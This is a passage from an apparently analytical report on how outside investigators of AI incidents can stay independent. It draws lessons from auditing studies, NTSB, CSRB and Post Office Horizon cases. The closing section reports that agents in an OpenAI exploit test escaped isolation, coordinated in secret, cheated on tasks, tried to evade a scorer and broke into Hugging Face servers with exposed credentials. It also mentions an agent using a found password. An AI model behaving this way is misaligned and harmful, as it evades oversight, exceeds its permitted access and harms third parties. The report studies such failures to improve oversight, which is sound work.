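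A good relationship may also help an auditor. In a separate study of thousands of factory audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained and when the monitoring programme signalled a cooperative approach, especially when both were true. However, an incident investigator may have to choose between helping a developer improve and exposing its problems.

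### Examiners, analysts and lawyers who change sides

Examiners at the US patent office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. Examiners and law firms see each other's names on their correspondence.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, traced the careers of the patent examiners who handled about 1.02 million applications, 63% of which succeeded. Examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them than would otherwise be expected. They could not have done this by choosing easy applications, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialism.

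Later patents cited the extra patents that examiners granted to their future employers 21% to 27% less often than comparable patents, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. If examiners had simply joined firms whose work they had learned to respect, the extra patents should have been good ones.

The leniency also extended to firms that an examiner might have joined but didn't. Examiners' grant rates were 4 to 7 percentage points higher for other law firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. Examiners were also more lenient in years when firms were hiring heavily. People often look for work near where they studied, and examiners who later left for law firms were more lenient toward firms near their old university. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that these patterns don't imply an explicit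 deal, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce them too.

Credit analysts, who judge how likely borrowers are to repay, often move to companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that departing analysts had inflated the ratings of their future employers before they left, but not those of the other firms they covered. The effect was modest. Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at about a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

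Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. She studied analysts who rated securitised debt, which is made by bundling loans and selling shares in the bundle. The investment banks that sell such debt were more likely to hire accurate analysts. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of a job at a bank improved, as Che's argument about ambitious regulators would predict.

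The results for government lawyers look even more favourable. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through civil cases about misleading accounts. According to Treasury & Risk (2012), the lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more aggressive than their colleagues, and more willing to refer cases for criminal prosecution or name a chief executive as a defendant. But the researchers also found some evidence that lawyers were lenient to please future employers.

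Critics have questioned how much can be concluded from the SEC study, which covers only cases that reached litigation. Michael Smallberg, an investigator who had tracked contacts between current and former SEC staff, said in The New York Times that many of these contacts came long before that stage. If a lawyer quietly let an investigation drop, the study would miss it. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, examined how the researchers had measured the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

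### Why the studies disagree

The studies probably disagree mainly because they make different comparisons. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts who never leave misjudge 20 securities in every 100, while those who later join a bank misjudge 12 in 100 overall but 18 in 100 when the security comes from their future employer. A researcher who compares leavers with stayers will correctly report that the revolving door attracts skilled people, while one who compares how leavers treat their future employer with how they treat everyone else will correctly report leniency.

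Kempf's data show signs of both patterns. On average, her analysts did no worse when rating their future employers, but ProMarket reports that their ratings of those employers' securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's, the rating agency where they worked. That brings her findings much closer to those of Cornaggia and colleagues, who also found that ratings were inflated before analysts changed jobs. Timing may also help explain the large effect among patent examiners, since those who leave usually do so after only a few years and so make most of their decisions fairly close to their departure.

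The SEC study mostly compares one group of lawyers with another. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that its main result is not specific to the defendant. Lawyers who were tough in general could still have been lenient with clients of the firm they hoped to join.

The future employer's interests probably matter too. A company with a lower credit rating pays more to borrow, and a patent firm whose applications fail has unhappy clients. But a law firm that defends people against the SEC loses little when the SEC is aggressive, and may get more business. If so, overseers who hope to be hired should be lenient when an adverse finding would hurt the future employer, and severe when it would only demonstrate their skill. The main results fit this idea reasonably well, although the studies weren't designed to test it.

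Another possible explanation is that overseers behave better when outsiders can check their work. A high rating looks wrong if the borrower defaults, whereas few people will ever revisit a single patent. Such checks may limit leniency, but they don't remove it. Cornaggia and colleagues found inflated corporate credit ratings even though these ratings are public and several agencies often rate the same company.

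Severity is also different from accuracy. Kempf measured whether analysts were right, while deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pushed, which they can do even in a weak case. An AI investigator could similarly write a dramatic report that impresses future employers but overstates what the agents did.

An investigator who hopes to work for the developer is much like the credit analysts and patent examiners, because an adverse finding directly hurts the future employer. One who hopes to join a consultancy that helps developers respond to investigations is closer to the SEC lawyers. The patent results also suggest that job prospects can affect an investigator who has no particular job in mind.

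### What carries over to AI investigations

The finding that probably applies best to AI is that oversight improves when the overseen party does not choose the overseer. Economists have found this in two very different settings, and AI developers currently invite most of their own outside investigators. The size of the Gujarat effect almost certainly does not carry over, because many of the auditors there were selling reports for less than the measurements cost. METR took no fee from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues read a large volume of evidence, so paying them from a central fund would have corrected much less.

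Random assignment also works less well when there are few auditors and few organisations to audit. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Suppose five teams are qualified to investigate AI incidents and one developer has three serious incidents a year. A random draw would still send each team back to that developer about every 20 months on average. A ban on return visits would use up all five teams in under two years.

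The small number of developers would also make bias harder to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann could recognise favouritism because each examiner dealt with many firms he or she was unlikely to join. An AI investigator who might plausibly work for any of the four or five leading developers could be lenient towards all of them, and comparing how the investigator treated each one would then show nothing unusual.

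Serious incidents are also rare. If investigators gave a developer false reassurance 29% of the time under the present system and 5% of the time under a better one, roughly the Gujarat figures, a trial would need about 40 investigations under each system for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. At ten serious incidents a year, that would take eight years, and the models and the investigators' methods would have changed completely by then. A smaller effect would take longer to detect. Requiring this kind of proof before changing how AI investigations work would in practice mean keeping the present system.

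The researchers would also have to know the right answer in each of the 80 cases. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again with the same equipment, though the readings were only roughly comparable because pollution varies from week to week. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators could not rerun the main model. A second team could read the same transcripts to check the first team's conclusions, which would catch careless or slanted reading. But if the developer had left out the worst transcripts, both teams would reach the same wrong conclusion.

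Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative to repeat measurement, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. In an AI investigation, a funder could mix some transcripts of known misconduct into the evidence and count how many the investigator found. This would be fairly cheap and would not require a real incident. It would measure how well investigators detect misconduct, but not how willing they are to publish it when the report names the developer.

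Perhaps the hardest difference to overcome is that an incident report is mostly a narrative. Pollution readings can be checked against a limit, and a cluster just below it is a recognisable sign of cheating. In the payroll case, one investigator might write that an agent "used a password it had found", and another that it "recognised a stolen password and used it anyway". Both could be true, and no statistical test would identify the first as lenient.

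Investigators could make part of the report easier to check by agreeing on some questions before they see the evidence. For example, they could decide in advance to count the transcripts in which an agent mentioned that the password belonged to someone else and then logged in. A second team could repeat the count on a random fifth of the transcripts, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. The two teams might still disagree about what the agent had understood.

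## Investigations in other industries that relied on the manufacturer

Investigators in other industries have for decades borrowed manufacturers' engineers and worked from manufacturers' records. Unlike the studies of auditors, a single investigation can't show how often this dependence changes findings, but it can show what obstructed the investigators and how they made progress. American crash investigators, a federal board that reviewed cyberattacks, and investigators of the British Post Office's accounting software all needed help from a company that their findings could harm. All three cases ended in adverse findings, though in Britain this took about twenty years.

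### The party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes and some accidents on roads, railways and water. It establishes the facts, decides on a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it can't regulate or fine anyone. It doesn't employ a specialist in every aircraft and engine, so it invites companies to lend it theirs under what it calls the party system.

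*Parties to the investigation*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits party status to organisations that had some connection with the accident and can supply qualified technical people. Where practicable, a company may not send anyone who was directly involved in the accident. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, has a right to take part in an aviation investigation. The NTSB chooses the other parties, and its guidance states that they cannot appeal its choice.

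The parties' engineers work in groups under an NTSB investigator. A manufacturer's engineer might help a group measure a broken part and explain what an undamaged one looks like. The head of the group then writes a factual report, which the parties check for accuracy before it goes into a public file. As the NTSB explains in *The Party System*, people in legal or litigation roles may not take part, and the parties have no role in the analysis or in writing the final report. The parties can only submit their own proposed findings. According to NTSB (2024) guidance, the Board's five members vote on the probable cause and on any changes to their staff's draft.

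The rules therefore try to let investigators use the manufacturer's knowledge while excluding its opinions. This is difficult because an engineer who advises a group on which measurements to take has already influenced the analysis. A company can also fail to mention something that the investigators don't know to ask for.

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in 1996. The NTSB suspected fuel vapour in the plane's centre tank. Boeing, a party to the investigation, told the NTSB that it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory. It later emerged that Boeing had studied flammable vapour in the centre tanks of military 747s. Without waiting for such a study, the investigators rebuilt much of the plane from wreckage, flew a leased 747 to measure how hot the tank became, and commissioned explosion experiments at the California Institute of Technology. In 2000 the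 NTSB concluded that vapour in the tank had exploded, and it criticised the design for placing heat sources under the tank. The NTSB reached this adverse finding without Boeing's study, though the study might have saved time.

### Who checks the parties

Concern about conflicts of interest led the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, to commission a study from RAND, a research organisation. The worry, as Salon (1999) described it, was that the people with the largest potential liabilities in a crash were helping to determine its cause. The Los Angeles Times (1999) also noted that access to an investigation can be valuable to an airline preparing for lawsuits from victims' families.

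Defenders of the system told Salon that it made the conflict of interest universal. This argument has some merit, because if an airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union all stand to lose, each has a reason to catch the others hiding evidence. The protection is weaker when every party would benefit from the same conclusion, or when there is only one party. In the payroll case from the first section, the developer and the payroll firm would have reason to check each other, but the payroll firm would understand very little of what the developer's engineers were talking about.

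In RAND's report *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) judged that the party system works well under most circumstances despite its inherent conflicts, and they recommended strengthening it. They also thought that a lack of training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. The conflicts and the lack of resources are related, because investigators who have fallen behind the technology have little choice but to believe the parties.

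Flight International reported RAND's view that the agency was "stretched to the limit" by a staff shortage and "insular" because it failed to use experts from universities and other agencies. Using those experts could reduce the agency's dependence on manufacturers without adding staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) still described a heavy reliance on experts with an interest in the outcome, both to gather facts and to analyze data. It also recorded a concern that industry was lobbying NTSB officials over the scope and wording of findings. Some experts again proposed closer ties with government laboratories and universities.

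The big crashes may also give too favourable an impression of the system. In the Arnolt Center's *Fly By*, student journalists questioned how independent the NTSB can be when it relies on outside help and often sends few or no people to the scene. An NTSB manual lists likely media coverage and the presence of a celebrity among the factors in deciding how to respond. NTSB officials told the journalists that they prioritise accidents likely to produce industry-wide recommendations.

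### Tesla's removal in 2018

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X crashed into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was steering. The driver died. The NTSB made Tesla a party to the investigation and needed its help to read the car's data. In its report on a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the NTSB had explained that nobody sold a tool for retrieving and interpreting the data in the car's control unit, so its investigators had to rely on Tesla to convert the data into usable measurements with Tesla's software.

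After Tesla broke the party rules by publishing crash data, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt phoned Elon Musk on 6 April to explain the rules again. Musk said he wanted Tesla to remain a party to the investigation, but a few days later Tesla issued another statement. In a letter to Musk, Sumwalt called the statement incomplete, complained that it speculated about the cause of the crash, and confirmed that the NTSB had revoked Tesla's party status (NTSB, 2018).

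Tesla claimed that it had already withdrawn. According to Fortune (2018), it objected to an agreement that would keep information from the public for more than a year, and accused the NTSB of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety". Tesla's objection to the delay was reasonable, because a party has to stay quiet for many months while journalists and customers form their opinions. But if only the company can read the data, it could use that year to publish whichever parts suit it, and no one could correct the impression in time.

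The NTSB still needed Tesla after removing it from the Mountain View crash investigation. Tesla remained a party to two other investigations, and the NTSB expected it to keep answering requests for data about the Mountain View crash. The NTSB's preliminary report in June included measurements from the car, which had sped up from 62 to about 71 miles an hour in the last three seconds before the crash. Nobody had braked during that time.

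The NTSB's final report, in February 2020, found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, and that Tesla's way of monitoring drivers' attention was ineffective. It also criticised the driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and had relied too much on Autopilot. The phone gave investigators evidence that Tesla did not control. No evidence has emerged that Tesla misreported the car's data, though the NTSB would have had trouble detecting a subtle error.

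Manufacturers did not always respond to adverse findings. When the NTSB met to adopt the report, Sumwalt complained that Tesla had still not replied to the recommendations it received after the Florida crash. Five other carmakers had replied to theirs.

### Boeing's missing record

A missing record hampered the NTSB's investigation of Boeing more than unreadable data did. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 near Portland, Oregon. Within about a month, the NTSB worked out that the four bolts meant to stop the plug moving had been missing, based on marks on the recovered plug and a photograph that Boeing workers had sent one another before the plane was delivered.

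Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and then closed it. Boeing's procedures required a record of this work. On 6 March the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that after two months the NTSB had neither the record nor the names of all 25 people on the door team. Boeing replied that early on it had named the employees it thought relevant, and it supplied the full list. It believed nobody had made the record. A week later Homendy wrote to the senators that the factory's security video was also unavailable, because Boeing routinely overwrote old recordings.

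The NTSB can subpoena records, and refusing to provide them is a crime or a contempt of court, but a subpoena cannot produce a document that does not exist. A tamper-evident log has the same limitation, since it can show that someone deleted an entry but not that someone failed to make one.

In June, Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice president at Boeing, discussed the investigation and possible causes of the accident in a briefing for journalists. Timothy LeBaron, the NTSB's aviation director, then sent Boeing's chief executive the second warning letter that year, writing that some of what Lund had said was either inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB (NTSB, 2024). The investigators therefore seem either to have learned something about the accident from a transcript of the briefing or to have learned that Boeing was giving reporters false information. LeBaron also objected that Lund had portrayed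 the investigation as a search for the individual who did the work.

The NTSB announced in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) that it would let Boeing stay in the investigation, rather than remove it as it had removed Tesla, but would stop sharing the information it was gathering. It also subpoenaed Boeing to appear at a public hearing, barred it from questioning the other participants, and arranged to give details of the disclosures to the Justice Department. The arrangement was clever because Boeing lost the access to information it valued but was still bound by the party agreement.

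Under the NTSB's party system, the investigator can withhold something the manufacturer wants, which is an early view of the evidence and the chance to explain it. The model of lost access in the section on theory left this out because it assumed that only the developer had something to withhold. The NTSB can withdraw this access and still demand the manufacturer's records. The only comparable threat for an AI investigator who was invited in is to leave and tell the public why.

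In June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow and document the procedure for removing parts. It also criticised the FAA's supervision. It never established exactly who had left out the bolts.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) by executive order in 2021 to do something similar for cyberattacks, but with much weaker powers. Officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency sat on it part-time alongside security specialists from companies including Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. It could not subpoena anyone. The Department of Homeland Security, which ran it, asked Congress for that power but did not get it.

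In August 2023 the department asked the CSRB to review an intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Hackers whom the board linked to the Chinese government had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to certify a user's identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it years earlier. A separate flaw let the key give access to government and business accounts as well.

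The CSRB relied on Microsoft for nearly all its information about what happened inside the company's systems, but the State Department had discovered the intrusion on its own. In June 2023, a custom alert written by the department's security staff picked up unusual access to its mailboxes, and the department told Microsoft. Even the best independent evidence in the case depended on a Microsoft product, though, because the alert used detailed records that the company supplied only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. Many of the other victims had no such records and could not have caught the hackers this way.

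Some of the CSRB's industry members worked for Microsoft's competitors, which raised the concern that they might be too hostile to the company, rather than too friendly, as is usually feared of overseers. Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair, recused herself from the review. Dmitri Alperovitch, who had co-founded the security firm CrowdStrike and since left it, took her place. Recusal deals with the most obvious conflicts, but it also removes some of the people who best understand the subject. If AI developers' employees sat on an incident board, nearly all of its technical members might have to recuse themselves from any investigation of a frontier developer, since each would work for either that company or a rival.

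The CSRB's review took about seven months and drew on interviews with and information from 20 organisations and experts. In its report, which the department published in April 2024, the board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It listed a series of avoidable errors and compared Microsoft unfavourably with other large cloud companies, whose practices it had also examined. Those companies had an interest in looking better than Microsoft, but they were also the obvious ones to ask about good practice.

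One of the board's findings depended more on repeated questioning than on access. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation that the hackers had probably got the key from a file left behind by a software crash. In November it told the board that this account was inaccurate, because it had found no such file containing the key. It did not correct the public version until March 2024, when the board was finishing its work and had asked repeatedly about a correction. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including that the hackers had a quantum computer, and still did not know how they had obtained the key. An outside reader of the September post could not have discovered any of this from it.

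The board had no subpoena power, but several things helped it investigate Microsoft. The company cooperated fully, according to the department, and had good reason to, because it sold a great deal of software to the government that was questioning it. The board's members knew enough to recognise a weak answer, and Microsoft had no veto over the report. Microsoft did not dispute the findings afterwards. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had cited, which makes it unlikely that rivals on the board had simply been settling scores.

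The CSRB's choice of subjects was less impressive. Biden's order directed it to begin with the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a software update. The board instead began with a flaw in a widely used piece of free software and never reviewed SolarWinds. A board that depends on an administration for its assignments may fail to investigate some incidents, even if it reports fearlessly on others.

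In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). The board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and it never finished. There is no evidence that Microsoft was involved in the decision. But the board existed by executive order, so the next president's officials could end it with a memo.

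### Fujitsu's evidence against subpostmasters

The Post Office scandal began with investigators who trusted a manufacturer almost completely. Fujitsu built the Horizon accounting system for the Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's post office branches. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the branches. After the Post Office began introducing Horizon in 1999, many of them found unexplained shortfalls in their accounts. The Post Office read their contracts as making them liable for the money. In England and Wales it could also prosecute them itself, which made it the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that the company prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014.

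Suppose Horizon reported that a branch was £20,000 short. The subpostmaster could see the total but not the underlying records, which Fujitsu held. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for an extract, but their contract covered only a limited number of requests a year, and the Post Office often prosecuted without one. If the subpostmaster blamed the software, Fujitsu could supply a statement that the system had been working properly. English law also helped the prosecution by presuming that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's files.

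Fujitsu's engineers recorded faults in one set of files and recurring faults in another, the Known Error Log. They sometimes seem to have attributed unexplained problems to user error. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution in several cases, including the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who was convicted of theft and imprisoned while pregnant. Her defence's computer expert had to look for faults without full access to Fujitsu's records of them.

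The courts allowed cross-examination and, at least in that trial, heard from an expert on each side, but this was not enough to uncover what Fujitsu knew.

### Second Sight

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to examine subpostmasters' complaints. The MPs agreed to the choice, but the Post Office paid the firm and controlled access to the documents.

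Both sides could use Second Sight's interim report of July 2013. The accountants said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software, a finding the Post Office emphasised. They also disclosed two defects that had affected 76 branches, and they criticised the Post Office's support and investigations.

Privately, the Post Office was more worried. According to its *Updated disclosure note in relation to the context for “The Clarke Advice”*, on 27 June it warned the solicitors who handled many of its prosecutions that the report would suggest Horizon might not be free of bugs, and that someone in the organisation appeared to have known. The next day the solicitors spoke to Jenkins, who had himself told Second Sight about the bugs. On 15 July one of their lawyers, Simon Clarke, advised that Jenkins had failed to mention known bugs in his expert statements and that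 the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness, and the Post Office had never instructed him properly in them.

Clarke's advice could have helped every subpostmaster whose conviction had relied on Jenkins. It did not reach those who were appealing until November 2020, more than seven years after he wrote it.

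Second Sight meanwhile worked on a mediation scheme for about 150 subpostmasters and asked for more evidence, including the Post Office's full legal files and old emails from Fujitsu's offices. The Post Office refused much of it. In March 2015 it closed the group that supervised the scheme and ended Second Sight's contract. Marshall (2022), a barrister who had represented some of the convicted subpostmasters, calls this "Sacking Second Sight". In its last report, in April 2015, Second Sight concluded that the Post Office had often failed to find the cause of a shortfall before it began legal action.

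Second Sight's work was still useful. Its two accountants had no legal powers, but their questions led a Fujitsu engineer to disclose bugs, and the Post Office's own lawyers then realised that past prosecutions were in trouble. Second Sight had no way to learn about the legal advice its questions had prompted, let alone publish it.

### The courts and the public inquiry

A group of 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office. The lawsuit gave them a right to relevant documents, which Second Sight had lacked in its investigation. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the Known Error Log. Once the claimants had it, their expert could compare Fujitsu's descriptions of faults with what subpostmasters had seen on their screens. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff there could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.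 In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs could have caused the shortfalls.

Fraser found the truth because the claimants had the funding to keep asking questions, but this was expensive. The Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million, and after the lawyers and the funders of the case had taken their share, the claimants had about £12 million left between them. Marshall opens his paper with a remark by an American judge, Travis Laster, that a judge can't investigate alone and has to depend on the lawyers' honesty about what they are withholding.

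The criminal appeals followed in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021). According to its summary of the case, the Court of Appeal had to consider the reliability of Horizon in the appeals of 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. It quashed 39 of the convictions. According to Guildhall Chambers, the court's two grounds were that a fair trial had been impossible and that prosecuting these people at all was an affront to the public conscience.

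The government had meanwhile set up a public inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, and in 2021 gave him legal power to compel evidence. The inquiry appointed its own computer expert to study Fujitsu's early fault records. By the time hearings ended in December 2024, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) had disclosed nearly 2.3 million pages of documents to the main participants and heard oral evidence from 298 witnesses over 226 days, compared with the six days METR and Redwood had at OpenAI.

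In the first volume of its final report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could show gains and losses that were not real. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, knew or should have known. Yet for all practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as it used the original system.

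Volume 1 is mainly about the victims and their compensation, and Williams has left the detailed history to five further volumes. In July 2026, he said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing them and would publish them all together. On 16 November, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still listed only Volume 1. One reason for the delay is that Williams must by law warn anyone he intends to criticise, and they can respond. The Post Office and Fujitsu can therefore point out mistakes, but Williams decides whether to change or remove a criticism.

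The police are also waiting for the inquiry's report. On 30 November 2026, Rowe reported for LBC in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives had interviewed 12 of the suspects under caution and would set out their timetable once the inquiry had published. They hope to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, nearly thirty years after Horizon's launch.

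### Powers, publication, staff and rival evidence

These cases are well known because the truth came out. If a manufacturer had completely fooled its investigators, there would be no official report of it. The cases are therefore much better evidence of what makes a finding against the manufacturer possible than of how likely one is.

| Investigator | Could it compel evidence? | Who controlled publication? | Technical staff | Evidence from outside the company |
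|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes | Its five members | Its own, plus the parties' engineers | Wreckage, the door plug, a driver's phone |
| CSRB | No | The government | Part-time members from agencies and industry | State Department records, other cloud companies |
| Second Sight | No | Second Sight wrote the reports, but the Post Office could end its contract | Forensic accountants | Subpostmasters' own accounts |
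| High Court, 2019 | Yes | The judge | None, but each side hired an expert | Subpostmasters, a former Fujitsu engineer |
| Horizon inquiry | Yes, from 2021 | Its chair | An expert it appointed | Witnesses and documents from many organisations |

The closest thing to a fair comparison of legal powers is between Second Sight and the High Court, which examined the same software and the same company. The Post Office could refuse Second Sight's requests, but it could not refuse a judge indefinitely. However, the claimants also had the advantage of a former insider as a witness, and they could build on what Second Sight had already found. The CSRB's success shows that voluntary cooperation can be enough when refusing would be expensive, as it would have been for a large government supplier. A developer that sold mostly to consumers might have less reason to cooperate.

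Neither compulsion nor cooperation recovered the missing facts about the door plug and the stolen key. The NTSB and the CSRB both made the gap part of their findings. Boeing should have had a record of the work, and Microsoft should have been able to say how it lost the key. An AI investigator could likewise make an adverse finding if a developer can't explain what forty of its agents were doing on a given weekend, whatever the agents turn out to have done. But the investigator would need an accepted standard for which records a developer should keep. The NTSB could point to Boeing's own written procedure, which the company had indisputably broken.

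A company's power to remove material before publication seems to matter more than its power to object. Parties to an NTSB investigation check the factual reports, and people whom Williams criticises can respond to him privately before he publishes. Neither arrangement has prevented severe conclusions in the reports published so far. OpenAI had more control over the METR and Redwood report because it had the right to redact it. Second Sight's experience suggests that control over a report's wording is not enough if the company can stop the work.

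None of these investigators had enough staff to work without the manufacturer's help. They needed enough expertise to notice when its answers didn't fit the evidence. The NTSB's specialists could tell from marks on a door plug that bolts had been missing, and the CSRB's members kept questioning an explanation that Microsoft had already published. The juries who convicted subpostmasters had nobody with the expertise to question Fujitsu's records, and independent funding would not have helped them much.

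Each adverse finding also drew on evidence the company did not control. This lesson may be the hardest to apply to AI, because an agent that runs on its developer's computers leaves no physical evidence like the door plug found in a back yard. Former employees may still talk, and a victim may have server records, but those records cover only part of what the agent did, as in the payroll case.

An investigator also has to be able to keep working after it publishes critical findings. Second Sight lost its contract within two years of its first critical report. The CSRB ended nine months after its report on Microsoft, though probably for unrelated reasons. The NTSB has continued through decades of disputes with Boeing, partly because Congress created it by law, but that gives its members only limited protection. In May 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his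 term had ended, and Brown challenged the dismissal in court.

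## The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI, July and August 2026

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with none of the legal powers of America's crash investigators. They worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, by invitation and without payment, and gave the company drafts before publication. They still published findings that it had reason to dislike. OpenAI's redactions seem to have hindered them fairly little. The limits on which questions they could ask hindered them much more, as did gaps in their transcripts until their last visit.

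### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, but some tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. From 8 July, agents used an internal software-package server to leave each other messages and get online. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours of meeting, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer, using login credentials that people had left exposed online, and about 700 agents joined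 in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own agents four days later.

### What the investigators could ask

OpenAI and the investigators settled their terms on 29 July, and work began that evening. The investigators were to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the other six closely resembled questions in a plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before.

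The agreement left out three other topics in METR's plan: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore study the agents closely but say very little about the company's conduct.

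OpenAI's extra question was reasonable, and Wijk and colleagues answered that the test had contributed. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to cheat. OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. But a faulty test explains only why the agents had an incentive to cheat. To explain why hundreds of them attacked another company, an investigator would also need to know what their training had rewarded. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have made them more likely to follow one another's orders, but the investigators could not pursue this further. Explaining the role of the test without the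 role of training makes the attack look more accidental than it may have been.

Most of the evidence also came from only part of the period under investigation. OpenAI set that period as 26 June, when it said an agent first gained administrator access to the package server, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from the eleven days before that. OpenAI told them that they had missed no critical steps, and that its switch to a new server on 6 July had erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI also reported that it had taken the old server offline and preserved its storage, so the messages may have survived there.

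Within these limits, OpenAI also used its right to redact the report. The private report Wijk and colleagues gave the company contained over a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, and of how much computation the agents had. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

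That statement is valuable because readers could otherwise suspect that almost anything had been redacted. But it applies only to what the investigators had written, so it doesn't cover information that is missing because the agreement didn't let them ask about it.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts that the company had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board. The full copy, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments, arrived late on the final day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

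On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the further data they would need to be more confident that they had seen all the relevant activity. They were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting everything would take substantial extra time. It invited the investigators back to ask about the data they already had.

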